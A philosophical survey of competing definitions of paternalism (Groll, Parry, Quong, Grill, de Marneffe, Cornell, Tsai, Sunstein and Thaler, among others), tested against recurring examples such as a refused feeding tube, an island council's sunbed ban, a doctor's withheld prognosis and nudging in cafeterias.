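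Bob's refusal works like an order. It is meant to exclude the question of what would be good for him from his doctor's deliberation, so she shouldn't weigh it against the benefits of the tube. When she treats it like an order, she treats his will as *structurally decisive*. Groll contrasts this with the authority of an expert, whose assertion gives us no reason to believe a claim we already know is false. Bob's doctor, however, can be certain that his refusal will do him no good and still have a reason to obey it.

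Carl needs the same tube and also insists that he doesn't want it. He is confused about where he is and suspects his doctor of conspiring against him, and he has never been competent to make such decisions, so a surrogate has to decide for him. What Carl wants still matters, but only because it affects what is good for him. Forcing the operation on him might traumatise him more than it helped, and Groll notes that this danger is greater with treatments such as dialysis, which need the patient's continuing cooperation. Groll also suggests that shaping one's own life can be part of living well even for someone who can't make medical decisions. If the surrogate finds that these considerations outweigh all the others, she will leave Carl alone because he wants to be left alone. She then treats his will as *substantially decisive*, which means that it prevails, but only after she has weighed it.

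On Groll's definition, A acts paternalistically towards B if A is trying to do B good and B's will isn't structurally decisive for A.

### Giving B exactly what he wants

Suppose Bob's doctor reasons about him as the surrogate reasoned about Carl. She weighs the benefits of the tube against how much he would hate having it, concludes that he is better off without it, and tells him that she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Groll imagines Bob replying, "What do you mean you have decided?"

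Bob gets what he wants because he wants it, but Groll still thinks the doctor has acted paternalistically, since she treated the decision as hers to make. If she had found the benefits a little greater, she would have reached the opposite conclusion. A definition that requires A to act against B's will can't distinguish her from a doctor who simply accepts the refusal.

A's act can also match B's wishes by luck. In another of Groll's examples, Sabina pays off her friend Ernest's debts without considering whether he would want her to. He desperately wants her to but is too embarrassed to ask. Groll allows that some people will see this as a paternalistic attitude rather than a paternalistic act, but even the attitude is hard to explain if paternalism means opposing what B wants.

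Begon adapted the case of the surgeon who operates before her patient can wake and refuse from one of Groll's. In Groll's case, Bob doesn't yet know that he needs a feeding tube, and his doctor inserts one without telling him, so she has no refusal to override. Groll says the doctor still acts paternalistically, because she can't be treating Bob's will about the tube as structurally decisive when he doesn't have one.

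This reasoning seems to apply equally to an ambulance crew who restart a stranger's heart. Groll discusses a similar worry about presents, which people also give for someone's good and often without asking. He replies that givers normally rely on tacit permission, and the ambulance crew could say the same. The surgeon who hurries to avoid a refusal can't plausibly claim tacit permission.

Carl's surrogate also acts paternalistically on Groll's definition, although she does nothing wrong. Groll brings back the negative judgment to explain which paternalistic acts are wrong. He describes two employers who ban trans fats from the staff canteen for their employees' good. Eleanor's employees have unanimously told her they oppose the ban, and she thinks their judgment is poor. Zella's employees have petitioned for it, and she agrees that it would be good for them but doesn't think she needs their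 permission. Both act paternalistically on Groll's definition. He thinks only Eleanor acts wrongly, because she sets her employees' will aside partly in the belief that they have a capacity for sound judgment and are failing to use it. Carl lacks that capacity, so his surrogate doesn't believe he is failing to use it.

Many people would find it odd to call Zella paternalistic for granting a petition. Groll isn't troubled by this, because he wants to distinguish two ways of complying with someone's will and says that the word "paternalistic" itself doesn't matter much.

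### A right over one's own good

Groll later explained the wrong in terms of rights. In *Paternalism and Rights*, Rob hides the keys to his own car so that his friend Fatima can't drive to a concert that may ruin her hearing. Fatima has no right to the car, but Groll argues that Rob violates her right, as a competent adult, to be the only person who acts solely or overridingly for her own good. Other people may act for her good too, but they need her authorisation, which she often gives implicitly.

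Jonathan Parry (2026), in *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)*, argues that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control how others may use their bodies or belongings. To "use" someone's good here means to treat the fact that an act would benefit her as a reason to do it.

This theory is about what makes paternalism wrong, but it also affects which acts count as paternalistic if we expect a definition to pick out the acts that people object to on these grounds. B doesn't have to lose an option or own the thing that A withholds. The wife who hides her own sleeping pills uses her husband's good as her reason without his permission, and the father who leaves one child's inheritance with a sibling does the same to that child. A doesn't need a low opinion of B either, so the sister who pays the surgeon also counts.

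It matters what B must do to exercise this control. In a Cambridge talk with the same title, Parry (2024) located the wrong in benefiting people "against our will", after they have rejected the benefit. LSE's February 2026 summary of the paper instead describes benefiting people "without adequately consulting our will". The surgeon who operates before her patient wakes fits only the second description, since he hasn't refused the operation and she hasn't consulted him.

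The broader wording also includes some innocent acts, unless "adequately" excludes them. Suppose a man is out when it starts to rain, and his neighbour takes in his washing for his sake, without having asked him. Parry could say that she knows what he would want, and Groll that he has tacitly authorised her. Quong's simpler answer is that she sees nothing wrong with the man's judgment and is helping because he is out.

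### Van Oosterum on excluding welfare

In *Paternalism and Exclusion*, Van Oosterum objects to theories by Groll, Enoch and, in earlier work, Parry. These theories explain the wrong of paternalism by excluding B's welfare from the reasons A may act on, or from the reasons that can justify A's act.

Van Oosterum adapts an example from Arneson in which Tom decides to kill himself because he has lost a job he wanted, or because someone else has adopted a rabbit he wanted. Tom is competent and not mentally ill, and he knows that he would probably change his mind later. Van Oosterum thinks it would be right to stop him. But Parry's earlier view implies that Tom's refusal of help prevents his welfare from justifying anything, which makes it hard to see what could make stopping him right. Some other reason might, such as his parents' grief, but stopping him for that reason would no longer be paternalistic.

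A defender of Parry might say that we wrong Tom by stopping him but are right to do so, just as we can be right to break a promise to help an injured stranger. Van Oosterum replies that Parry can't give this answer, because only Tom's welfare could justify a paternalistic rescue, and Parry's view already rules out Tom's welfare as a justification.

The same problem arises with property. Someone may take a neighbour's car without permission to get a dying man to hospital, because the man's life justifies taking it and isn't the neighbour's to control. But if Tom controls the use of his own good, Tom's rescuer has nothing comparable to appeal to. Parry suggested to van Oosterum that his own view could instead treat using someone's good as a kind of trespass that the good can still justify. This would allow the rescue, but van Oosterum doubts that it would leave Parry with a distinctive theory.

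Groll and Enoch make the weaker claim that B's autonomy excludes acting for the sake of his welfare, even though his welfare remains a good reason to act. Van Oosterum says that if this exclusion always holds, we may never stop Tom, and that if a large enough loss of welfare can override it, we are weighing B's will after all. Groll and Enoch could exempt extreme losses, but van Oosterum thinks any such limit would be arbitrary and would let outsiders decide how much harm a person may choose for himself. Van Oosterum would rather weigh welfare against autonomy openly, case by case.

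This does not refute Groll's definition, since someone who saves Tom for his own good can be acting both paternalistically and rightly. But it raises a question about how firmly A must treat B's will as settling the matter. A doctor might accept Bob's refusal without weighing it, but be willing to stop Tom. If treating a will as structurally decisive means that no amount of welfare could have changed her mind, she is paternalistic towards Bob because of what she would do to Tom. It seems better to ask only whether she weighed Bob's welfare in deciding about Bob.

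### The offer of a flat

A widower of seventy-eight lives in a house with steep stairs and has often told his daughter that he wants to stay there. She has never doubted his good sense, but his eyesight is poor, so she reads his post for him. One day it includes an offer of a ground-floor flat, which he has a week to accept. She thinks about his hip, his garden and how miserable he would be in a place he hadn't chosen, and concludes that he is better off where he is. She turns the flat down and forgets to tell him about it.

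On Groll's definition, the daughter acted paternalistically, because she gave her father's wish a great deal of weight but only as part of what would be good for him. She also acted paternalistically on Fox's restated account, since she took over his decision out of love. Parry could point out that she had a week to consult him. Quong's account implies that she didn't act paternalistically, unless she kept quiet because she thought the choice would upset him too much. Her father may still be annoyed if he finds the letter, no matter how highly she thinks of him.

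Suppose a housing officer moves an old man she has never met into a flat against his will, because she believes old men are too proud to take the risk of stairs seriously. She wants to prevent a fall but has no special feeling for him. Quong and Groll would both call this paternalistic. Fox can agree only if the officer's general wish to prevent falls counts as caring about him.

The daughter might also have thought her father was a fool to stay in the house, but turned the flat down only because he had told her to refuse any offer. Then Quong, Groll and Fox would all agree that she wasn't being paternalistic, even if she complained about his stubbornness during the phone call.

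## Whether motive or effect decides

The father loses his flat whatever his daughter's reason for making the phone call. Quong, Fox and Groll give motive-based definitions, which classify her act by what she wanted, what she thought of him and how she weighed his wishes. Someone more concerned with his loss might prefer an effect-based definition, which would classify her act by what it did to his options.

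The difference matters most for laws, because people can vote for the same law for unrelated reasons. Suppose all three members of an island's council vote to ban sunbeds. Ruth knows that sunbeds cause skin cancer, and she thinks the users are too vain to look after themselves. Colin doesn't mind what people do to their skin, but the island pays for their treatment and he wants to save the money. Denise has no opinion about sunbeds, but she has an election coming and her voters dislike the salon's owner.

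Most of the definitions count only Ruth's act as paternalistic. Dworkin, Gert and Culver, Archard, Quong, Fox and Groll all require A to be acting for B's good, and Colin and Denise aren't. Shiffrin drops that condition, but her definition still excludes Colin, because he isn't substituting his judgment for the users' on anything that is theirs to control, unless that includes the hospital budget. It also excludes Denise, who isn't judging anything. Even Ruth's act might not count on Quong's definition if she thought the users just hadn't heard about the cancer.

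So the interference account is partly motive-based too. It requires a certain effect, but the effect is never enough. A definition based on effect alone would be hard to defend, because the islanders would also lose their sunbeds if the salon owner retired, and that wouldn't be paternalistic. Adding that the loss must do them good doesn't solve the problem. In *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, Grill (2018) imagines someone who goes through forced rehab, suffers terribly and returns to drugs, but twenty years later turns the experience into a bestseller. That lucky benefit hardly makes the treatment paternalistic.

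Justification is a more serious alternative to motive as the test of paternalism. Grill observes that forcing an addict into rehab to cure her seems paternalistic, whatever the justification. But forcing her into rehab for some other motive and justifying it by the good it will do her also seems paternalistic. Denise, who only wants votes, does something similar if she tells a public meeting that the ban will save young people from cancer, because she is asking the islanders to accept it for their own good.

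### Mixed motives

Suppose that Ruth would also quite like to save the island some money. Taken strictly, the "only because" in Dworkin's definition means that this second motive stops her from being a paternalist. Grill finds this very strange. He adds that if we are generous about what counts as a reason for an act, there will always be some other reason, so no act will be paternalistic.

On a more charitable reading, "only because" means that A would not have acted without that reason. Ruth's thought about money then makes no difference if it wouldn't have been enough to move her by itself. But if either the money or her concern for the users would have been enough by itself, she doesn't act paternalistically on this reading, even though she is as sure as ever that they can't look after themselves. By the same test she isn't voting to save money either, so the test implies that she is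 voting for no reason.

Archard asks only that B's good be A's main reason. Grill argues that this is both too narrow and too wide, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose Ruth won't restrict anybody unless the reasons for doing so add up to at least ten points. If she gives six points to the savings and five to the users' health, the savings are her main reason, but she would have voted against the ban if she had ignored the users' health. Opponents of paternalism usually object when B's own good decides the matter in this way, but Archard's condition excludes such cases. Now suppose she gives ten points to the savings and twelve to the users' health. Their health is her main reason, so anyone who rejects paternalistic acts has to reject the ban, even though the savings alone were reason enough for it.

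John Kleinig suggests that an act is paternalistic *to the extent* that concern for B motivates it. This sounds sensible, but Grill doubts that it can tell us how strongly to object. If only the strength of the concern for B matters, we ignore everything else in the act's favour. If its share of the total matters, we get odd comparisons. A ban with ten points for protecting other people and ten for protecting the users is half paternalistic, whereas a ban with two points for protecting others and one for protecting the users is only a third paternalistic. We would have to object more strongly to the first ban, although it has five times as much to be said for it on other people's account. (Bullock avoids fractions by counting an act as paternalistic if B's good is among A's reasons at all, however marginal.)

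Some of these objections hold a definition to too high a standard, because they wrongly assume that an opponent of paternalism must reject acts in proportion to how paternalistic they are. She can say that Ruth was mostly being paternalistic and that the savings would have justified the ban anyway. Similarly, we can say that a man gave a large sum to a hospital partly to show off without thinking that the hospital should return part of it. But if she says this, she is judging the ban by going through the reasons for it and deciding which ones to count, not by how paternalistic it is.

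### Grill's pairs of actions and reasons

Grill applies the word "paternalistic" to an act paired with a reason, never to either alone. He calls such a pair an "action-reason" and counts it as paternalistic when the act interferes with a person and the reason is that person's own good.

In his example, a man seizes a friend's cigarettes because the friend has emphysema. An onlooker who opposes paternalism rejects this reason, giving it no weight in favour of the seizure, though she may still think the emphysema is an excellent reason to offer the friend advice. But she also knows that the friend was about to smoke in a small closed room with his child. Taking the cigarettes for the child's sake isn't paternalistic, so she can approve of the seizure while rejecting the man's reason for it.

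On this view, banning sunbeds for the users' health is paternalistic whether Ruth is moved by their health or Denise merely cites it in a speech, but banning them to save money is not. Grill can apply the word "paternalistic" to each reason separately, so he doesn't have to choose between motives and justifications or decide how much of Ruth's vote was for the users' sake.

One act can also affect several people. Suppose a policeman separates two men who are about to fight. If neither wants to be hit, the policeman protects each man by restraining the other, and Grill sees no paternalism in that. If both want the fight, restraining one also denies the other the fight he wants. Doing so for the other man's good is then paternalistic, even if the policeman never touches him.

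A drawback of this view is that "Is the ban paternalistic?" no longer has a yes-or-no answer. Grill allows that we may call an act paternalistic in a derived sense if it belongs to a paternalistic pair that matters enough. He also admits in the 2018 chapter that his view makes for a very long answer in complicated cases. A sunbed user might not mind, since she would learn from it that Ruth had treated her like a child and Colin hadn't, which is true and could help her decide how to vote.

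Grill's proposal, however, leaves open what counts as "interference", which he expects each theory to define. So he can explain how the wife's worry about her husband combines with her hiding her own sleeping pills, but he can't tell us whether hiding them counts as interference, as it must for the combination to be paternalistic. His definition also makes no reference to superiority or condescension. Grill considers this an advantage, but Quong and Shiffrin would say that he has left out what people object to in paternalism.

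### De Marneffe's double test

Peter de Marneffe, in *Avoiding Paternalism* (2006), objects that on a motive test any non-paternalistic motive would make a policy non-paternalistic, however poor the policy's justification. If all three councillors had Denise's motive, the ban wouldn't be paternalistic, even if the only decent argument for it was that it would be good for the users. A defender of motive tests can reply that the councillors have done something worse than paternalism, since they have taken away people's freedom to keep their seats. Even if they have, a user who complained that the only argument for the ban was her own good would not feel that they had answered her by admitting they did it for votes.

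Cornell reports that de Marneffe, who raised the objection about speed limits, also finds a tension in Shiffrin's project. Shiffrin wanted to show that courts can refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts without being paternalistic, so she offered a non-paternalistic rationale for refusing. But if motive determines whether an act is paternalistic, her rationale can't show that the judges who refused were not being paternalistic, because they may never have thought of it. She could answer that she was showing judges how to keep the doctrine without being paternalistic, which is a more modest but reasonable aim.

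De Marneffe's own definition is about government policies. A policy is paternalistic towards B if and only if

1. it limits B's choices, by deterring B from doing something or making it harder to do;
2. B prefers her situation without this limit;
3. the government has the policy only because people in the relevant political process believe, or once believed, that it will benefit B; and
4. nobody can fully justify the policy without counting its benefits to B in its favour.

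Under the fourth condition, whether a policy is paternalistic depends partly on how good the argument for it is. If treating the islanders' cancers costs so much that the savings alone would justify the ban, the ban isn't paternalistic.

De Marneffe's third condition is that a concern for B's good must actually have motivated somebody. It is needed because justification alone is too narrow a test. De Marneffe considers counting an act as paternalistic if it would be fully justified with B's good included among the reasons and not fully justified without it. But as Grill explains, some well-meant restrictions do so much damage that even counting B's good wouldn't justify them, so they wouldn't be paternalistic on this test.

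Grill complains that the definition now excludes every case with the motive but not the justification, or the other way round. This seems right, and it is especially awkward for de Marneffe. A council of three people like Denise still isn't acting paternalistically, because none of them supports the ban for the users' sake, so his own objection to motive tests applies to his definition too. A council of three people like Ruth isn't either if the savings would have been enough to justify the ban, even though none of them has looked at the hospital's accounts. We could hardly expect a user to withdraw her complaint about those three because an accountant later found that the savings justified the ban.

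The definition works better for deciding which laws an opponent of paternalism should want to repeal. She can accept a law that can be fully justified without appealing to B's good, regardless of who voted for it or why. Grill accepts that the justification test and his own proposal agree about which acts are justified. They differ over how people should reason, since under his proposal a legislator is also wrong to count B's good in favour of a law that is unjustified anyway.

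### Cornell on what an act expresses

Cornell defines paternalism by what an act implies, not by its motive or whether it is coercive. A's act is paternalistic towards B if and only if it involves giving B some benefit, though not necessarily a net one, and implies that A knows better than B what will benefit B. He means this to cover acts that imply B has too little willpower. The implication depends on how a reasonable person would take the act, so A can imply something without meaning to.

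Cornell argues partly from decisions made by groups. Some legislators vote for a helmet law to protect riders, and others vote for it to reduce health costs, to please a donor who makes helmets, or to do what their constituents want. Cornell thinks it is hopeless to look for one intention behind the law. Grill raises the same difficulty, and shows that the usual ways of handling mixed motives work less well as the group gets larger. If a law is paternalistic only when protecting riders is the sole reason for it, one member who votes for it to help her career is enough to make it non-paternalistic. If protecting riders only has to be one reason among many, one member with that motive is enough to make the law paternalistic.

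Another test is whether the law would have passed without the votes of people like Ruth. On the island, where two votes make a majority, it would have. Cornell replies that we seldom know such things, and that the test fails in a clear case. If every legislator voted for the helmet law to save riders from themselves, but would have voted for it anyway to save money, the law would not count as paternalistic under this test, even though it looks like a textbook example.

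Douglas Husak adds that a law can stay in force while the reasons for keeping it change. He suggests judging whether a law is paternalistic by its best rationale. Grill points out that, on this test, somebody who thinks B's good is *never* a good reason for interfering with her would have to say that no law is paternalistic, which is an absurd conclusion for an anti-paternalist.

Cornell also asks how a legislator can use the word "paternalistic" while she is still deciding how to vote. Suppose a constituent urges Denise to vote against the ban because it is paternalistic, presumably meaning that something is wrong with the ban itself. If motive decides whether the ban is paternalistic, she can't tell whether he is right until she learns why Ruth and Colin are voting for it, and they may be waiting to learn her motive too.

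This rests on a general argument that intentions don't affect whether an act is permissible. Cornell borrows an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson in which Alfred, who wants his sick wife to die, buys what he thinks is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Alfred is a dreadful man, but he may certainly give it to her. If intention doesn't affect whether an act is permissible, and paternalism does, then paternalism can't consist in an intention. One could reply that "paternalistic", like "malicious", criticises the person more than the act. Cornell finds this plausible, but thinks it can't explain why people offer "that would be paternalistic" as a reason against a law that nobody has passed yet.

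This is a good argument against relying on motives, but it supports Grill's view at least as well as Cornell's. Denise can ask whether the users' health ought to count as a reason for stopping them. She doesn't need to know why her colleagues vote as they do or have a theory of what bans express.

Cornell's other argument is that people can be paternalistic by accident. A park ranger puts up a sign forbidding climbing on some rocks to protect a delicate lichen. She isn't thinking about the climbers, but they lose access to a challenging ledge where there have been some recent accidents, and they call the sign paternalistic. A father buys his grown-up daughter a business suit that he thinks she will like, though she has no wish to work in an office. Cornell grants that the climbers and the daughter may be mistaken about what the ranger and the father intended, but he thinks that correcting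 the mistake doesn't necessarily remove the wrong.

The suit example is fairly convincing, because the father really has presumed to know what his daughter's life is like. The lichen example isn't, because climbers who heard about the lichen might still want their ledge back, but would probably say that they had *thought* the ranger was being paternalistic.

Secret paternalism is harder for Cornell to explain. The doctor who tells a dying patient that he is well expresses nothing else to him, and if she lies competently he never learns otherwise. Cornell could say that the lie expresses something insulting to anyone who knew the facts. But an onlooker would surely want to know whether the doctor lied to spare the patient or because she was too tired for a long conversation. If the onlooker has to know her motive to work out what the lie means, then the meaning depends on motive. Cornell partly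 allows for this, since he says that motive can matter when it helps to fix an act's meaning and denies only that it matters in itself.

Cornell gives more weight to the justifications available for an act. Moving the clocks forward in summer gets people out of bed earlier for their own benefit, but the government can say that it doesn't doubt anyone's judgment, because a worker can't shift her day by an hour unless everybody else does too. Cornell therefore denies that this is paternalism. He does not reach the same conclusion about a helmet law that legislators defend on grounds of cost, because he takes them to mean that they care about riders' bad choices only when somebody else has to pay. So he would presumably call the sunbed ban paternalistic even if all three councillors had Colin's motive.

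That doesn't follow, because Colin needn't think that the users are making a bad choice. He could tell them that a tan is a good bargain for people who don't pay their own hospital bills, and that he would probably buy one himself. The users may not welcome this, but he would be crediting them with knowing what is good for them.

### Experiments on why people restrict others

Real policies nearly always have several purposes, so it is hard to tell how often people restrict others solely for the good of those restricted. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) designed an experiment that excluded the other purposes. In Cologne, 303 participants each decided which of three options a later participant could choose from. They could remove up to two options, and their decisions did not affect their own pay. One menu offered €15 in six months and nothing today,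 €10 in six months and €3 today, or €1 in six months and €5 today.

They could also send advice, so nobody had to remove an option just to express disapproval. The later participant ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so removing one couldn't spare him a struggle with temptation.

On average, participants removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time, the middle one 11.6% and the most patient one 5.1%. In the main part of the experiment, 38.3% of them never removed anything. Ambuehl and colleagues tested whether participants meant their restrictions to help. They asked which set of options was better for the other person, and had participants choose between sets that came with small additions to or deductions from that person's pay. Participants generally believed that their restrictions helped. When they could give another person an extra euro at no cost to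 themselves, 86.3% did so, and this group removed the least patient option just as often as the whole sample did.

The researchers then delayed every payment by a week. Participants restricted others' choices slightly more, when they should have restricted them less if their main worry had been that others couldn't resist immediate cash. Participants who were patient with their own money imposed more patience on others, and wrongly assumed that other people's choices would resemble their own. But participants also considered what the other person wanted, and demanded more patience from people who described themselves as impatient and unhappy about it than from people who were content to be impatient.

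Quong's definition requires a negative judgment about the other person, and the removals alone don't show whether the person making them held one. Someone who removes the €5 option because she believes in patience has a view about what is good for the other person, but she may not think he is weak or muddled. She would then be acting for his good without the judgment Quong requires, much like the sister who paid for the heart operation. She may instead think that anyone who gives up €9 in total for a little cash today must be reasoning badly.

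The experiment can't show that paternalism requires a benevolent motive, because Ambuehl and colleagues took that requirement from Dworkin's 1972 paper and used it to decide whether the restrictions they observed were paternalistic. If the participants had acted out of spite, Ambuehl and colleagues would have concluded that the restrictions weren't paternalistic, rather than that paternalism can be spiteful. *Paternalism in Groups* (2023) also starts from a classification. It calls interventions purely paternalistic when they affect only the person making the choice, and separates them from interventions that also benefit a sustainability cause.

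Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues surveyed about 60,000 people in 58 countries for *Paternalism Across the World* and found a stronger preference for soft than for hard paternalism. This is evidence about which policies people want, but someone can support a mild intervention either because she doesn't think it is paternalistic or because she thinks it is and doesn't mind.

A more relevant survey would present the sunbed ban with Ruth's, Colin's or Denise's reasons and ask people whether it was paternalistic. If most people said yes whichever reasons they were given, defenders of motive-based definitions could no longer claim to describe ordinary usage. But people might call the ban paternalistic just because they disliked it, so the survey would also have to ask them to explain their answers. Cornell's accidental cases would be easier to test. A researcher could show climbers the ranger's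 sign, ask what they thought of it, then tell them about the lichen and ask again.

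## Withholding information, persuading, nudging and doing things for people

A ban on sunbeds stops people from using them, but much of what people resent as paternalism in families and hospitals doesn't stop them from doing anything. A doctor may keep quiet about a test result, for example, or a canteen manager may move the cake to the back. Anyone who calls such acts paternalistic has to explain what the doctor or manager did to the other person beyond wanting to help.

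### Keeping quiet and lying

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that he has heart failure, but not that most people with his results die within two years. Everything she says is true. She thinks that if he knew, he would brood and waste the time he has left.

Buchanan (1978), in *Medical Paternalism*, offers a definition that covers doctors who withhold information. A acts paternalistically toward B by interfering with B's freedom of action or freedom of information, or by deliberately misinforming B, when the alleged justification is B's own good. Because the definition lists information separately from action, a doctor's silence can be paternalistic even if no one can identify a choice it interfered with. Because it also lists misinforming, the same is true when a physician falsely tells a widow that her husband died instantly.

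It is less clear what freedom of information is. Perhaps B has it as long as nobody obstructs his attempts to find things out. A doctor who tells the nurses not to answer a patient's questions would then interfere with the patient's freedom, but a doctor who never raises the subject would not. On this reading we don't need to know what the patient has a right to know, because A can obstruct B's inquiries whether or not B is entitled to the answers. But it leaves out the doctor who takes advantage of a patient who asks nothing because he doesn't know there is a prognosis to ask about.

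Alternatively, B might have freedom of information only if people tell him what he is entitled to know. This covers the quiet doctor, but it brings back the right to information that Dworkin also mentions. That right does separate some cases that seem different. Suppose the patient plays golf with a retired cardiologist, who notices his breathlessness, guesses the rest and says nothing because he too expects the patient to brood. Many people would say that only the doctor interfered, since it was her job to tell the patient. A test of what the patient would want to know might not separate the two cases. Quong doesn't need to separate them, because he doesn't require interference, and the doctor and the friend both acted on the same low opinion of how the patient would cope.

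For Dworkin, staying silent interferes with someone only if she had a right to the information, but lying seems to interfere whether or not she had that right. So the physician interferes with the widow if he tells her that her husband died instantly, even if she had no right to the truth. If he says only that her husband died in the water, and talks about the funeral before she can ask more, she may go home with the same false belief, but he has interfered only if she had a right to the rest.

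In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dworkin admits it is hard to identify what a lie interferes with. Coercion attaches a penalty to an option. A lie can make an option harder to take without adding a penalty, and it hides the difficulty from the person who faces it. Suppose A lies to B. If autonomy concerns how B reflects on her own values, A could damage it by persuading her that, say, politeness causes mostly misery. But if A lies about how to get what B wants, her values are intact and she is only less likely to succeed. Ordinary ignorance can also make people fail, and Dworkin doubts that someone who picks the wrong medicine because of bad information has chosen without autonomy. Perhaps her choice was only less voluntary. He concludes that lying interferes with something significant in B's choices and actions, but that philosophers still need to work out what.

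This gap is awkward because lying was supposed to be one of the clear cases. Shiffrin can be more definite. It was up to the widow to decide how much to know about her husband's death, and the physician decided for her because he thought he was the better judge.

The accounts also treat failed lies differently. Dworkin points out that the listener may know he is being lied to. Suppose the patient has already read his notes when the doctor tells him that he has many years ahead of him. She hasn't changed his beliefs or choices, so a defender of the interference account can say at most that she tried to act paternalistically. On Quong's account she did act paternalistically, because her attempt to benefit him doesn't have to succeed. The patient has as much reason to feel patronised as if he had believed her.

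Placebos count against Quong's definition. Dworkin describes a doctor who misleads a patient about an inert pill because she has good reason to think he will be better off for taking it. Buchanan's definition covers this case, and so does Dworkin's if distorting someone's practical reasoning interferes with autonomy. But the doctor needn't think badly of the patient's reasoning, willpower or emotions. She may lie because she expects that, if told the truth, he would correctly conclude that the pill contains nothing useful and get less relief from it. Quong then seems committed to saying that she isn't acting paternalistically, though the patient would probably think she is.

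### Warning and persuading

A warning gives B information, so it looks like the opposite of what the quiet doctor did. Dworkin says that a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with any smoker's liberty or autonomy. Quong's account also excludes most warnings, because A usually warns B on the assumption that B lacks a fact and will use it sensibly. That assumption becomes less plausible when A keeps repeating the warning. For example, a husband who reads the packet aloud whenever his wife lights a cigarette can't assume that she doesn't know what it says.

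Even a first warning can be paternalistic on Shiffrin's account. Suppose a woman asks her surgeon not to go through the rare complications of her operation, because she knows she would lie awake thinking about them. He goes through them anyway, because he thinks it would do her good to face facts. How much she hears was up to her, and he has overruled her about it, much as the bank manager did when he arranged an unwanted overdraft. (If he is only protecting himself from a lawsuit, he isn't substituting his judgment for hers in the same way.)

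Shiffrin regards reasoned discussion as the respectful alternative to paternalism. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that it isn't always respectful. Offering B reasons can be paternalistic when

1. A does it because he distrusts B's capacity to recognise or weigh the reasons that bear on her good;
2. A conveys this lack of confidence to B; and
3. A intervenes in B's sphere of agency.

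Suppose Hilary has two job offers and a week to choose. On the first evening, her brother emails her a four-page comparison that favours the safer job. It is accurate, and he describes the drawbacks fairly. He sends it because he expects the other job's salary to distract her from asking about the hours. Hilary can tell, because he has never sent their sister anything like it. She had wanted to work out for herself what mattered to her, but now she can hardly think about the jobs without agreeing or disagreeing with his comparison.

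Begon explains Tsai's point as follows. A can pre-empt B's deliberation by giving her reasons, and so prevent her from exercising her autonomy without opposing anything she has decided. The surgeon who operates before his patient wakes also pre-empts deliberation, but more crudely. The brother's email would be harmless if Hilary had asked for it, if he had waited until she had thought about the offers, or if he had written only to tell her that one of the firms was about to go bankrupt.

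It isn't obvious that A must convey his distrust for his act to be paternalistic. If he must, the brother could avoid acting paternalistically by pretending that he had made the comparison for a friend. In his own summary, Tsai connects paternalism with the distrust itself and adds that giving reasons sometimes also conveys insult and intrudes. It seems better not to require that A convey his distrust, because an email that hid it well would pre-empt Hilary's thinking just as effectively.

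Someone who defends an interference account could count the email as paternalistic by saying that it interferes with Hilary's decision-making, but she can delete it, and it contains only good reasons. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is *epistemically* paternalistic. Joshi, in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, describes epistemic paternalism as interfering with other people's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good, which roughly means so that they have better beliefs. This fits the brother only partly, because he cares about Hilary's beliefs as a means to her having a better job. The difficulty about interference also remains, because if sending Hilary true and relevant information interferes with her inquiry, it is hard to see why a librarian who helps her doesn't interfere with it too.

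Hilary might also have told her family that she wanted to decide alone. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, accepts that persuasion can be paternalistic but holds that the wrong lies in acting against the agent's will. On this view, her brother would wrong her by ignoring her request, even if he thought highly of her judgment. In that case, Quong's definition would not count his email as paternalistic, but Groll's might, because he didn't treat her wish to decide without advice as settling the matter.

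Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, replies that Tsai's examples depend on factors other than the persuasion itself. Hilary's case fits this reply, because the trouble comes from the timing and from what her brother thinks of her. But Tsai claims only that some persuasion is paternalistic, and he can accept that the circumstances make it so.

Galley also argues that A can be paternalistic by not trying to persuade B. In his example, David is on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation when he meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He has arguments ready but keeps them to himself because he thinks she is incapable of weighing them. Galley builds on Shiffrin's definition, but Dworkin, Quong and Fox would all deny that David acts paternalistically, because he isn't keeping quiet for Rebecca's good. He is worried about the child and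 wants to avoid a frustrating conversation. "Dismissive" seems a better word for him. If he had kept quiet to spare her a sleepless night, his case would be much closer to that of the doctor with the prognosis.

### Nudging

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler define a "nudge" as any feature of the way a choice is presented that predictably alters people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. In their best-known example, a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level and cake somewhere less convenient. They call their programme "libertarian paternalism", and it is libertarian because anyone who wants the cake can still have it.

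They call it paternalism because they define a policy as paternalistic if it tries to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off, as judged by themselves. In an earlier article, which Cornell quotes, they explain that planners who nudge are "self-consciously attempting to move people in welfare-promoting directions" and not just tracking what people would have chosen anyway. This definition keeps the own-good condition but drops the interference and consent conditions. It excludes nudges meant to benefit people other than those being nudged, such as Dworkin's example of nudging building managers to install lift buttons in braille.

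Dworkin thinks that Sunstein and Thaler could replace "paternalism" with "benevolence" and lose nothing important. Thaler lends this some support in a 2015 book, where he writes that giving a stranger accurate directions to the nearest subway station is paternalistic in his sense. Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, calls this an egregious example of an unhelpful definition, because it makes it hard to see why anyone would have qualms about paternalism. He adds that the definition is also too narrow. It excludes a standard case, the doctor who gives blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness, because the doctor rejects the patient's own goals.

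Hausman nevertheless agrees that paternalism needn't involve coercion. He thinks Mill's readers came to assume it must because Mill was writing about liberty and so said little about posted warnings and other non-coercive measures. Hausman defines a policy as paternalistic towards B if and only if it aims, for B's benefit, to substitute the policy-maker's determination of what B should do for what is properly within B's own domain of judgment or action. This is Shiffrin's definition with the own-good condition restored and the belief in A's superiority removed. Hausman thinks this belief explains why someone acts paternalistically but isn't part of what makes the act paternalistic.

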